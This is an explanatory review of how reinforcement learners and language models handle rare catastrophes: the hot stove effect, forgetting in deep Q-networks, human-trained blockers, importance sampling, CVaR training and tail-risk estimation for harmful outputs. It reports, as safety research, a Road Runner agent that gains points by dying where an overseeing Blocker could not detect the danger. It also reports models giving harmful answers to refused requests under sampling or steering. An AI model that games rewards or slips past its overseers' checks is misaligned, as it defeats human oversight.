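Full feedback gives the learner a chance to correct its mistakes, but with partial feedback it learns about the gamble only by taking it. Suppose the learner with α = 0.3 tries the gamble first and then always takes the option with the higher estimate. It keeps playing until its first loss, which takes its estimate of the gamble to −2.3 or lower. It then switches to the sure 0 and never plays again, because its estimate of the gamble no longer changes.

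This happens at any learning rate above 1/11. At lower rates, or with a plain average, the learner can keep gambling after an early loss if enough gains came before it. For example, a plain average stays positive if the first loss follows more than ten gains. But because the gamble loses points in the long run, the average will eventually fall below zero, and the learner will then stop gambling for good.

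Stopping is the right decision here, even if the learner made it for a poor reason. On average, it collects nine gains before its first loss, so it ends up 1 point down. With full feedback, the same learner would do worse, because it would keep returning to the gamble and lose about 63 points over 1,000 rounds.

The result is worse if the gamble is a good one. If the probability of the loss is 5% instead of 10%, the gamble gains 0.45 points per round on average. The learner still quits after its first loss, and then gives up that average gain indefinitely. More than 99% of learners will have quit within 100 rounds. The learner ignores the possibility of a loss until one happens, then becomes far too cautious, and nothing in its later experience can correct this.

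A group of such learners can look moderately careful even when none of its members are. Suppose many of them face the 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 100,000 points. After 1,000 rounds, about 90% are still playing because they have never suffered the loss and give it no weight. The other 10% stopped only after suffering it. An observer who saw only these percentages might wrongly conclude that the learners give the loss some weight, but too little.

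Denrell and March (2001) named this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. They proposed it as an alternative to the usual explanation, character or culture, for why people and organisations appear to dislike risk and change.

Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, proved that a widely used algorithm called ε-greedy has the same tendency, even though it never abandons any option completely. It usually takes the option with the highest average payoff so far, but with a small probability ε it picks an option at random.

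Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0 and the other gives +1 or −1 with equal probability, so both average 0. If ε shrinks towards zero slowly enough that the algorithm never stops exploring, the probability that it chooses the safe option still approaches 1. The proof tracks the total reward from the risky option. While this total is positive, the algorithm picks the risky option almost every round, so the total changes quickly and soon returns to zero. While the total is negative, the algorithm picks the risky option only when it explores, which is rare, so the total can stay negative for a very long time.

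The theorem assumes that the risky payoffs are symmetric, so it does not directly cover a gamble with frequent small gains and a rare large loss. In simulations, Haupt and Narayanan found the same aversion to risk with one asymmetric distribution. They also found that this aversion could last a long time when the risky option was better on average.

They offer two corrections. One gives more weight to outcomes from options that the algorithm was unlikely to choose. The other adds a bonus to the estimate of any option that the algorithm has rarely tried. Both remove the aversion to risk under the conditions of their theorems, by making the algorithm more likely to return to an option that has produced a loss. That is useful if the loss is small and the estimate is wrong. If the loss is catastrophic, the harm from a second try may far outweigh the value of the information.

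### Fewer trials are enough to cause the bias

Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that the hot stove effect appears even when a learner only tries an option less often after bad results, without abandoning it.

In Denrell's main example, a learner draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It draws ten more if their average is positive, but only one more if it is negative. The average of all the payoffs it has drawn then has an expected value of −0.141 instead of 0, and is negative for 58.7% of learners.

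The reason is that good and bad first impressions get different amounts of correction. If the first two payoffs average +1, the ten later draws bring the expected final average down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If they average −1, the single later draw leaves it at −2/3. In general, if the first k payoffs have an average of x and the learner then draws n more, the expected final average is

true mean + Cov(x, k/(k + n))

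The fraction k/(k + n) is the share of the final sample that comes from the first impression. When a higher x leads to a larger n, this share falls as x rises, so the covariance and the bias are both negative for any payoff distribution. Denrell also proves a version of this result for the update rule with a fixed learning rate.

Even ideal reasoning does not remove the effect entirely. A Bayesian learner starts with correct beliefs about how good options generally are and updates them by the rules of probability. Its estimates are right on average across many options, but more than half fall below the average value of the options. In simulations with the same sampling rule, the share below average was 53.4% when payoffs were fairly predictable and 57.7% when they were noisier. Bayesian learners with low estimates have less evidence, so they hold those estimates with less confidence.

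When large losses are rare, the hot stove effect and the neglect of rare events can occur together. Under Denrell's sampling rule, a learner facing the gamble of +1 or −10 plays twice, then plays ten more times if it is ahead and once more if it is not. Its expected final average is −0.55, much lower than the true value of −0.1. Yet about 60% of learners end up with a positive average and would keep taking the gamble. Learners who lose in the first two plays end up with very low estimates, which pull the average down, while most of the others see one loss or none. Denrell's result that most learners end up too pessimistic applies to symmetric payoffs, whereas a rare large loss makes the payoffs highly asymmetric.

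An experimenter could therefore conclude from the agents' average estimate that they fear the gamble too much, or from their choices that most of them neglect its danger.

### Why distorted perception can leave a one-step choice unchanged

A theorem by Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, seems to contradict much of this. They argue that rare disasters can surprise a decision-maker even in a world that never changes, if the decision-maker misjudges how likely and how bad certain events are. They call such an event an S-black swan. It has a small but real probability that the decision-maker treats as zero, and it would do much more harm than the decision-maker believes.

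They represent these errors with two functions based on prospect theory, one that distorts rewards and one that distorts probabilities. Their first theorem is that if the decision-maker acts only once, the best action in the distorted world is also the best action in the real one. But the gamble with a 10% chance of losing 10 points is a single choice, and treating the chance as 5% reverses that choice by changing the gamble's apparent value from −0.1 to +0.45.

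The explanation is that, in the one-step case, the theorem gives each action in a given situation one fixed reward, R(s, a). The proof compares the action with the highest R(s, a) to the action with the highest distorted reward, u(R(s, a)). The function u never reverses the order of two rewards, so the same action is best under both. The other function distorts the probabilities of what happens after the action, so it has no effect in a problem that ends there. The one-step case therefore contains no rare loss that an agent could underweight. Fitting the gamble into this framework would require replacing it with its expected value of −0.1, which already weights the loss correctly.

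A gamble with a random outcome needs a second step. Lee and colleagues include one in an insurance example, where someone can pay 15 for insurance or accept a 1% chance of losing 1,000. The person first chooses, then arrives in a state that determines the loss. Going uninsured costs 10 on average, so it has the better expected value, but someone who gives the 1% chance a weight above 1.5% will buy insurance. The distortion now affects the probability of arriving in the bad state, so it can change the decision. Another of their theorems confirms that with three states and two steps, distorted probabilities can change the best policy even when the decision-maker perceives every reward correctly.

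Lee and colleagues also prove that the error from limited data shrinks to zero as experience accumulates, while under certain conditions the error from distorted perception stays above a fixed minimum. They assume these distortions and don't measure them in any real agent. A fixed learning rate also causes an error that more data does not remove. With full feedback and α = 0.3, the learner takes the losing gamble about 63% of the time after a thousand rounds, and still does after a million.

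## Game-playing agents that repeat known catastrophes

A deep reinforcement learning agent can cause a disaster it had learned to avoid. One reason is catastrophic forgetting (the word "catastrophic" describes the forgetting, not the disaster). A deep agent uses one neural network to estimate how good actions are in every situation, so an adjustment made for one situation also shifts its estimates for others. If its recent data contain no disasters, nothing corrects a shift that makes a disastrous action look good again.

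### How success removes the evidence

The deep Q-network, or DQN, is an agent best known for playing Atari video games. For each action a in a situation s, its network estimates the total future reward, Q(s, a), and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. If the action earns a reward r and leads to a new situation s′, training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

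where the maximum is over the next actions a′, and γ is a discount on later reward. A disaster therefore lowers the estimate for the action that caused it, and repeated updates pass the effect back to the actions before it.

A DQN stores past steps in a buffer and trains on random batches of them, a method called experience replay. If it trained on each step as it happened, consecutive training examples would be very similar, and an agent that moved to a new level of a game might forget how to play the old one. In the usual version, which *Learning to Play* (2026) describes, the buffer holds the last N steps and every stored step is equally likely to be drawn.

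Suppose the buffer holds a million steps and an untrained agent has a disaster every 10,000 steps. The full buffer then contains about 100 disasters, and a batch of 32 steps includes one about every 300 updates. Training on these examples teaches the agent to avoid disasters. After another million steps without one, new data have replaced all 100. The network keeps changing with every update, and the value it estimates for a disastrous action may eventually rise above its estimates for the other actions. If it does, the agent takes that action, new disasters enter the buffer, and the agent learns to avoid them again until those examples are also replaced.

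An unlimited buffer would only slow this down. After 100 million steps, the same 100 disasters would make up one stored step in a million, and a batch would include one of them about once every 31,000 updates. In the simple learner with a high learning rate, later gains from the same gamble outweighed the loss, but here experience of quite different situations can have the same effect.

### The deep Q-network and "intrinsic fear"

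*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first circulated in 2016) demonstrated the problem in a game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, and each turn moves about 0.01 to the left or right, with some random noise. The reward each turn equals the player's position, but going past either end means a fatal fall. The solution is to move right when the position is below some threshold and left when it is above.

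A DQN quickly learned a good policy, but with more training it began to move right from every position and fell off the top. The reward rises all the way to the edge, so a network that no longer predicts the fall is likely to rate moving further right as better. In Cart-Pole, a standard test in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the DQN eventually kept failing at a constant rate, although a perfect policy never drops the pole.

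Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability F(s) that a situation will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. After each catastrophe, the situations just before it go into a danger buffer, which keeps them permanently. Safe situations go into another buffer, and the fear model trains on equal numbers from each. Leaving out the discount, the DQN's target becomes

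r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

The designer chooses the fear factor, λ. With λ set to 40 in Adventure Seeker, all the agents with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, when the fear model gave only a few steps' warning, some agents survived for millions of steps, but others kept failing because the warning came too late to keep the pole up. Lipton and colleagues therefore extended the warning to 20 steps.

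They also tested the fear model on three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, it raised scores and reduced the number of lives lost. In Seaquest, it raised the score, but the agent lost lives at about the same rate. In Freeway, the ordinary DQN never scored in the time allowed, while the agent with the fear model learned to play. Because the ordinary DQN never learned Freeway, it had nothing to forget, so this result shows only that the extra signal speeds up learning.

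With the penalty included, Q(s, a) no longer estimates reward alone. Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward the agent can lose as a result. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy enters danger states with a probability of at most ε, the penalty lowers the agent's average reward by at most λε. When ε is 1%, this limit is 0.005 per step with λ at 0.5, but 0.4 with λ at 40, which is a large part of the maximum reward of 1. The guarantee is therefore of little use to an agent that must work close to danger.

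The fear model also overestimates the danger, because half of its training examples come from the danger buffer. Suppose only one situation in 1,000 is a danger state, and a particular situation leads to catastrophe 1% of the time. A model trained on equal numbers of dangerous and safe examples would estimate that chance at about 91%.

Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying catastrophic states more often, but this did no better than the ordinary DQN, which suggests that missing data was not the whole problem. They concluded that the agent needs to recognize the danger zone around a catastrophe as well as the catastrophe itself.

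### Blocking catastrophic actions in Atari games

Lipton and colleagues argued that simply increasing the penalty would fail, because the penalty disappears from the buffer along with the disaster. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested large penalties in *Trial without Error*, a study of human oversight.

The study defined one kind of catastrophe in each of three games: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level of Road Runner. For the first four and a half hours, a person watched every frame and replaced any catastrophic action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty for the attempt. A separate network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate the person and took over. Its training had finished by then, so later play could not overwrite what it had learned.

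The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 0.005 per frame without oversight to 0.0001. Other agents received the penalty but nobody blocked their actions, and they never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a game, so a catastrophe was never worthwhile. (In Space Invaders, the software clipped all rewards to +1 or −1, so a large penalty was impossible.)

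To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the blocked agent still attempted a catastrophe in Pong. They varied whether the agent was still learning and whether it sampled actions from its policy's probabilities or always took the most probable one.

| Choice of action | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Random, by the policy's probabilities | 0.0001 | 0.012 |
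| Always the most probable | 0.0001 | 0.079 |
| Random, by the policy's probabilities | 0 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable | 0 | 0 |

While the agent was learning, it attempted a catastrophe about once in 83 episodes. The rate was higher without the randomness, and only setting the learning rate to zero lowered it. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between about 10^-9 and 0.3 as training continued.

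This agent used an algorithm called A3C, which trains on its latest steps and has no replay buffer. A penalty could therefore change the network only through the updates made just after the attempt, and later updates could reverse that change. Agents relapsed both with and without a buffer.

When training stops, the agent keeps the policy it has at that moment. An agent frozen when its probability of making this mistake is 10^-9 will almost never make it, but the same agent frozen at 0.3 would make it often. Developers therefore need to test the exact version they deploy, since an earlier or later one may behave very differently.

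Overseeing an agent also takes more time as it gets better at avoiding catastrophes. Training the Blocker for Pong took about 120 examples of catastrophes. At first one observation in 166 was catastrophic, so the person collected enough examples in about four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, the rate fell to about one in 100,000, and collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

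In Road Runner, an agent that dies at the right moment replays part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the second. After 16 million frames, one agent found a way to do this in a corner of the screen where an early version of the Blocker failed to detect the danger. Better memory would not have solved this problem, because the agent was repeating a disaster that raised its score.

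### Forgetting in more recent agents

Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms that whether an agent retains a skill depends on what is in its buffer of stored experience. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars to park in four kinds of space, one after another, for 500,000 steps each. PPO and Drama lost the first skill soon after the task changed. SAC, which had a buffer of a million steps, kept it until about step 1.25 million. By then the buffer had lost half of the first task's data, and the remaining half filled a quarter of it. All three algorithms could learn the four tasks together when the tasks alternated at random, so the networks had enough capacity for all of them.

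Nolle and colleagues also tried to reduce PPO's forgetting with elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. This method reduced the average loss of performance on those tasks only from 0.90 to 0.76, where 1 is a complete loss.

Agents may forget even when the task stays the same. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, measured forgetting by training a learner on its own predictions. These contain nothing new, so if the learner's predictions change on average, it has lost something. The researchers found some forgetting in every deep learning setting they tried, including a DQN on Cart-Pole and networks whose data always came from the same source. A moderate amount made learning faster, so removing all of it might slow learning. The result also suggests that even if disasters still appear in recent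 data, agents can repeat them because ordinary updates disturb old knowledge.

Some agents don't noticeably forget. *ASH* (2026) describes an agent that learned to play Pokémon Emerald. When its final version restarted the game, it reached the early milestones faster than it had the first time. But every successful run requires the skills for reaching those milestones, while an agent gets no practice with a disaster it avoids.

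Retaining skills doesn't guarantee safety. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), changing the task could increase safety violations even when the situations relevant to safety stayed the same. One method reduced forgetting and earned more reward, but did not keep the agent within its safety limits.

### Replaying failures on purpose

Drawing stored steps with equal probability can bury a rare event among ordinary ones, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Prioritized experience replay draws step i with probability

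P(i) = p_i^α / Σ p_j^α

where the priority p_i is usually the size of the network's prediction error for that step, plus a small constant. With α = 1, a disaster with a thousand times the error of an ordinary step comes up a thousand times as often. A standard correction then reduces the effect of steps that come up too often. At full strength, it leaves a disaster with no extra weight on average, only more frequent and smaller reminders.

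The weakness of this method is that a step's priority falls once the network predicts the disaster well. Software usually updates the priority only when it draws that step, so if the network later forgets the disaster, the priority stays low and the step that would reveal the problem is rarely replayed. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) adds that a large error may be noise, which the network can't learn to predict through more replay.

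Prioritized replay has had mixed results. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a simulated car on recorded traffic in which the risk was nearly always close to zero. They used prioritized replay to sample steps more often when the network misjudged the reward or the risk. Under the strictest safety limit, with the car trained to protect everyone, the average risk to other road users was 0.071 with prioritized replay and 0.165 without it. Prioritized replay reduced this risk in five of the six combinations of training goal and safety limit, though risk varied widely between traffic scenes. But Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, found that no version of prioritized replay they tested consistently beat equal sampling in control tasks.

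A separate store of failures avoids the problem of falling priorities. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) used one to train a safety predictor for a simulated four-legged robot. A fixed share of every batch came from the store, so that the predictor would not forget failures as they became rare. The robot coped with disturbances better than robots trained by the comparison methods, but Ju and colleagues did not test the system without the store, so the store's contribution is unknown.

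The share of old data can be small. If 5% of the training data is old, only about 4% of batches of 64 contain no old examples. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) points out that this holds no matter how rarely the current policy would produce such examples.

Developers now use similar methods with language models. *Self-ReSET* (2026) stores the beginnings of a model's own unsafe reasoning and uses them in later training. *Reflective Context Learning* (2026) applies the idea to a written playbook that a model consults. It stores tasks that the model has failed and repeats them, dropping each task after several successes in a row. This saves effort but makes it harder to notice if the model later starts failing the task again.

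### Lost evidence or too little weight?

The disasters in these games are rare in a different sense from the losses in the human experiments, where each gamble had only a small chance of a loss. In Adventure Seeker, a player who always moves right is practically certain to fall, and falls become rare in the data only because a good policy avoids the edge. A DQN that walks off the hill has lost what it learned about the action's outcome, which is a different error from treating a 10% chance as 5%.

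The Pong results also suggest that lost evidence is the cause. The probability of a catastrophic action changed by a factor of up to 300 million while the game and the penalty stayed the same. A fixed tendency to underweight the penalty would not produce such swings. Saunders and colleagues measured action probabilities, not the network's estimate of the penalty, so they could not observe the loss of evidence directly, but it best explains their results.

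An agent can also relapse because the weight given to harm changes. Many safety methods multiply the penalty for unsafe behaviour by a number that rises while the agent exceeds a safety limit and falls once it complies. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) suggest in *SGPC* that the falling number lets reward dominate again and draws the agent back over the limit. Such an agent may estimate the harm correctly throughout, and replaying its old failures would not stop the relapse.

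## Simulated driving and control agents with failures too rare to sample

Some trained agents fail so rarely that ordinary testing never catches a failure. Failures are also scarce in their training data, and an agent learns to avoid them only if they occur there. The game-playing agents forgot disasters they had already experienced, but an agent that fails once in 100,000 attempts may have experienced almost none during training.

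Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured how often trained agents failed in two simulators. Driving agents steered a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. Humanoid agents had to keep a humanoid body standing from a random starting pose and failed if it fell. The researchers trained five agents of each kind and tested them in episodes, each a complete attempt from a fresh start. The median driving agent crashed about once in 1,000 episodes, and the median humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000.

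The humanoid agents had trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes. A tester would need more episodes than that to have a 95% chance of seeing the median agent fall at least once. Developers usually test agents for much less time than they train them, so they would probably conclude that the agent never falls.

Uesato and colleagues also took 50 versions of a humanoid agent from different points in its training and tried to identify the safest. After 500,000 ordinary test episodes split among them, 36 versions had never fallen. In a much longer test, with 160,000 episodes per version, all but two fell at least once. The first test was therefore too short to reveal that at least 34 of those 36 versions could fall.

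### Learning from earlier, weaker agents

A program could learn to recognise dangerous starting poses, but it would need many examples of falls, and the fully trained agent rarely falls. Uesato and colleagues used records from earlier in training, when the agent fell far more often, because the starting poses that led to falls then were likely to be among the harder ones later. They trained a network on these records to predict the chance of failure from the starting pose and the agent's stage of training.

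To find a failure, the researchers drew 10,000 random starting poses, started the trained agent from the one a predictor rated riskiest, and repeated this with new poses until the agent fell. For the median humanoid agent, this took 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 under random testing. Finding a fall took six minutes instead of 77 hours, or 76 minutes including the time to train the predictor. For the median driving agent, the search chose from 1,000 random tracks each time and found a failure in five episodes instead of 1,000.

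The predictor can greatly overestimate how often the finished agent falls and still be useful, because the search only needs a roughly correct ranking of which poses are most dangerous. If the finished agent fails in ways that its earlier versions never did, the records from those versions are little help.

A simpler search reran the agent from every start that had caused a failure in training. It took about 10,000 episodes to find a failure for the median humanoid agent, but it found none for one of the five. That agent had learned to handle all the starting poses that had made it fall in training, but it still fell from others. Replaying old failures can therefore make an agent look safer than it is.

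### Why training runs short of failures too

Many training methods adjust an agent using averages over a batch of recent episodes. With 400 episodes in a batch, a failure that occurs in 1 in 110,000 episodes appears in about one batch in 275. The other batches contain no evidence against an adjustment that makes the failure ten times as likely, so training will reinforce that adjustment if it also earns slightly more reward. The agent then gives the failure no weight solely because the failure is missing from its data.

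Uesato and colleagues saw signs of this in their 50 versions. Average reward usually rises fairly steadily during training, but the humanoid's reliability went up and down, and the last version was not the safest. They attribute this to how rare failures were, but forgetting could produce the same pattern, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

A very large loss also makes an average harder to estimate. Suppose that losses lie between 0 and a, and that a tester wants to be confident, with probability 1 − δ, that the true average loss is at most ε above the measured one. A standard guarantee requires this many episodes:

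n = a² ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

If the largest possible loss becomes 1,000 times greater, the guarantee requires a million times as many episodes. This is a worst-case figure, but every method that relies on plain random sampling has this problem. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a company that considers one crash bad enough to outweigh 100 million miles of faultless driving. Its car is worth deploying only if it crashes less than once in 100 million miles, and the company would have to drive it at least that far to find out.

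### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gets around the shortage by making failures common and then correcting for the change. The experimenter first raises the probability of the failure in a simulator. Each outcome x then receives a weight, which is its true probability p(x) divided by its altered probability q(x). The experimenter multiplies each reward r(x) by its weight and averages the results over n trials:

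estimate = (1/n) Σ [p(x) / q(x)] × r(x)

Take the earlier gamble that usually gains 1 point but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 100,000, with an expected value of about −9. Suppose the simulator raises the chance of the loss to one half. A loss now has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so it counts as −20. A gain has a weight of 0.9999/0.5, or almost 2, so it counts as about +2. If five of ten plays are losses, the estimate is

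(5 × (−20) + 5 × 2) / 10 = −9

The estimate varies with the number of losses, but a single loss is enough to make it negative. The chance of no losses in ten altered plays is 1 in 1,024, so 99.9% of learners would correctly refuse the gamble after those plays. After 1,000 ordinary plays, about 90% would accept it.

Without the correction, the average would be about −50,000, and the learner would refuse many gambles worth taking. Importance sampling can make up for missing samples only if the designer knows the true probability of the loss. A designer who wrongly believed that the loss happened once in a million plays would count each loss as −0.2, and the estimate would be about +0.9 however many plays the simulator ran.

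In *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) built the correction into a standard algorithm for learning value estimates. Their version also sets the altered probability as it learns, sampling the rare event more often the more that event contributes to the value estimate. An event responsible for half of the estimate comes up about half the time. They first tested it on small random problems in which an event with a probability of 0.001 brought a very large reward. The ordinary algorithm's estimates were less accurate even with 2,300 times as many steps of experience.

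Their larger test used a simulated telecommunications network linking ten cities, in which each link normally broke about once every four years. The algorithm made each link break about once every 54 days in the simulator. Its estimate of the network's value settled quickly, while the ordinary algorithm's estimate fluctuated widely and took much longer to reach the same figure.

This method requires the rare events to be independent of the agent's actions and the designer to know their true probability. Broken cables meet these conditions better than a driving agent's own mistakes. Uesato and colleagues altered only the starting conditions, whose probabilities they knew, so they did not have to change the cause of the failure. They scaled each start's probability by the square root of its predicted chance of failure, then reweighted the results to correct for this. To estimate the failure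 rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability, they needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 for the humanoid and 750 instead of 11,000 for the driving agent.

### When the altered samples miss a way to fail

The weights correct the estimate only if the altered simulator can produce every kind of failure, and in practice it must produce each kind reasonably often. Otherwise the estimate will usually be too low. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) compared several estimators on fixed agents. One agent landed a simulated spacecraft while random disturbances altered its controls. Another turned left across the path of an oncoming car.

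The table shows each method's average estimate over five runs. The cross-entropy method repeatedly shifts the simulator towards conditions that have led to failures. Accelerated Policy Evaluation (APE), which Xu and colleagues developed, learns at each moment which disturbances make a failure more likely.

| Method | Failed landings per 1,000 (true figure 1.30) | Crashes per million turns (true figure 1.70) |
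|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 1.38 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.13 | 0 |
| APE, with situations sorted into coarse categories | 0.00 | 2,449 |
| APE, with continuous models | 1.28 | 2.78 |

For the lander, the cross-entropy method's estimate was only a tenth of the true rate. Its five runs agreed closely, so a developer judging by consistency would have trusted the estimate. At the intersection, the method generated more crashes than the best version of APE but still estimated the probability of a crash at almost zero. Xu and colleagues suspect that it concentrated on a few ways of crashing and ignored the rest. They warn that such underestimates could lead developers to deploy agents they trust too much. Even the best version of APE gave estimates at the intersection with a standard deviation of 2.88 per million, which was larger than the true rate.

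*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows the problem in a simpler case, where a controller balances a pendulum that can fall left or right. When the estimator learned one altered distribution for continuous disturbances, it tended to find falls in only one direction, and its estimate was about half the true failure rate. With two distributions, each specialised in one direction, the average estimate came within 4% of the true rate.

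The missing failure was easy to notice for a pendulum, which has two obvious ways to fall, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a car can fail in traffic. It is also impractical to check the estimate by ordinary sampling, since Corso and colleagues calculate that a failure rate of one in a billion would take about 100 billion samples to estimate with a 10% error.

### Training on the worst outcomes

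Another approach changes what the agent tries to achieve. Instead of the average outcome, it maximises the average of the worst outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk or CVaR. The designer chooses a fraction α, such as the worst 5%. For a total reward R that varies continuously, the definition is

CVaR_α(R) = E[R | R ≤ q_α]

where q_α is the level that R falls below with probability α.

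The earlier gamble has a 5% chance of losing 10 points and an expected value of +0.45. In 100 typical plays, it produces 95 gains of 1 point and five losses. The worst ten plays are the five losses and five of the gains, so the CVaR at 10% is −4.5, and an agent that maximises CVaR prefers a sure 0. In effect, the agent raises the weight of the loss from 5% to 50%. CVaR is designed to overweight rare bad outcomes in this way, and at level α it gives a worst outcome with probability p a weight of p/α, up to a maximum of 1.

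A common way to train for CVaR is to run a batch of episodes, keep the worst fraction, α, and learn only from those. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) notes that designers often set α between 1% and 5%, which discards 95% to 99% of the data. With 400 episodes and α at 5%, the agent learns from 20.

Focusing on those 20 episodes helps only if the disaster is among them. With the 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 100,000 points, about 96% of batches contain no loss. Every episode in such a batch gains 1 point, so the worst 20 also average +1 and the gamble looks better than a sure 0, even though its true CVaR is about −199.

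An agent trained on its worst episodes can also fail to learn from its good ones. Greenberg and colleagues built a maze with a short route past a guard post and a longer, safe route. A guard was present in 20% of episodes and took away 32 points on average. The short route had the best average reward, and the long route had the best CVaR at 5%. While training for CVaR, an agent took the long route in up to half of the episodes in a batch. But none of these episodes was ever among the worst 5%, so the agent never learned from them, a problem Greenberg and colleagues call "blindness to success". In most of the worst episodes, the agent wandered without reaching either the guard or the target. These episodes all had the same score, so the algorithm had no differences in score to learn from.

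The solution has two parts. Training starts with all the episodes and gradually narrows to the worst 5%, so the agent sees successful strategies first. The cross-entropy method also increases the frequency of guards that penalize the agent in the simulator, and importance weights correct for this increase. Only the combination worked. The agent learned the short route when training used only the gradual narrowing, and it failed to discover the long route when training used only the extra guards.

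They also trained agents to follow an erratically driven car closely without hitting it. The leading car made an emergency stop with a probability of 0.002 at each of 20 decisions, so about 4% of episodes contained one. An agent trained for average reward had rare accidents. An agent trained for CVaR with more frequent emergency stops and turns kept a greater distance and avoided those accidents completely. Its CVaR cost at 1% was 28% lower than that of the other agents. Another agent trained for CVaR with stops and turns at their normal frequencies did worse on that measure than the agent trained for average reward. The extra caution therefore required a simulator that let the training program change how often the leading car braked or turned, as well as a cautious goal. Nobody had to specify which of these actions were dangerous, because the cross-entropy method learned that from the agent's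 worst episodes.

### Rare outputs of language models

Researchers now apply these estimation methods to language models, where the rare event is usually something the model writes, such as harmful instructions, rather than a loss that follows from its choice. A small probability matters because of the number of users. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so an output with a probability of one in a million could appear thousands of times daily (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*).

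Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*). When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The figures for Olmo-3-7B were 0.3% and 17.9%.

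Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse, sample answers from the altered model, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This can estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers instead of 10,000. They also found that harmless rewording of a request can change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to the probability for another.

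Liu and colleagues use the original model instead of the unsafe version. Their method pauses the model partway through its answers, copies the unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event, and drops some of the others. It divides the probability among the copies so that the final estimate is right on average. They compared it with two methods that sample from an altered distribution, using 1,024 samples each. For one request about illegal goods, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 0.25% based on 10,000 ordinary samples. One of the older methods estimated zero in all five runs, Angell and colleagues' method averaged 0.57%, and Liu and colleagues' method averaged 0.31%. The estimate of zero was clearly wrong, although the 0.25% figure is itself uncertain because it is based on about 25 harmful answers.

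These two methods estimate risk for a given prompt, while Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, vary the prompt. Their method finds the prompts that produce the most extreme answers, searches for more prompts whose answers are at least as extreme, and repeats. If one prompt in ten passes the first threshold, and one in ten of those passes the next, the probability of passing four thresholds is 1 in 10,000, although no step had to find anything rarer than one in ten. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for extremely long answers, and could estimate probabilities with as few as 200 evaluations. But a program generates the prompts from a mathematical distribution, and they stress that the results don't estimate how often real users would see the behaviour.

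*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a small test set to real use. It measures how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast the risk across the number of queries expected after release. The forecast assumes that future queries will resemble past ones, so a new kind of misuse could make it too low.

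### Whose decisions the estimate changes

Estimating a failure's probability doesn't change an agent's policy unless someone uses the estimate in training or gives the agent a way to consult it. Most of this research is meant to inform developers. Uesato and colleagues used their estimates to choose among the 50 versions of the humanoid agent, without changing how any of them behaved, and found one more than three times as reliable as the one ordinary testing would have selected. Eshra and colleagues suggest using their estimates to compare models and decide where to concentrate safety training.

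*Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) uses tail estimates to choose among sequences of agents. In one example, a drone can reach a room by two routes, and separately trained agents fly each stretch. The algorithm selects the sequence with the lowest risk of a near miss. This makes the whole system safer, but the individual agents learn nothing about the danger and fly as they did before.

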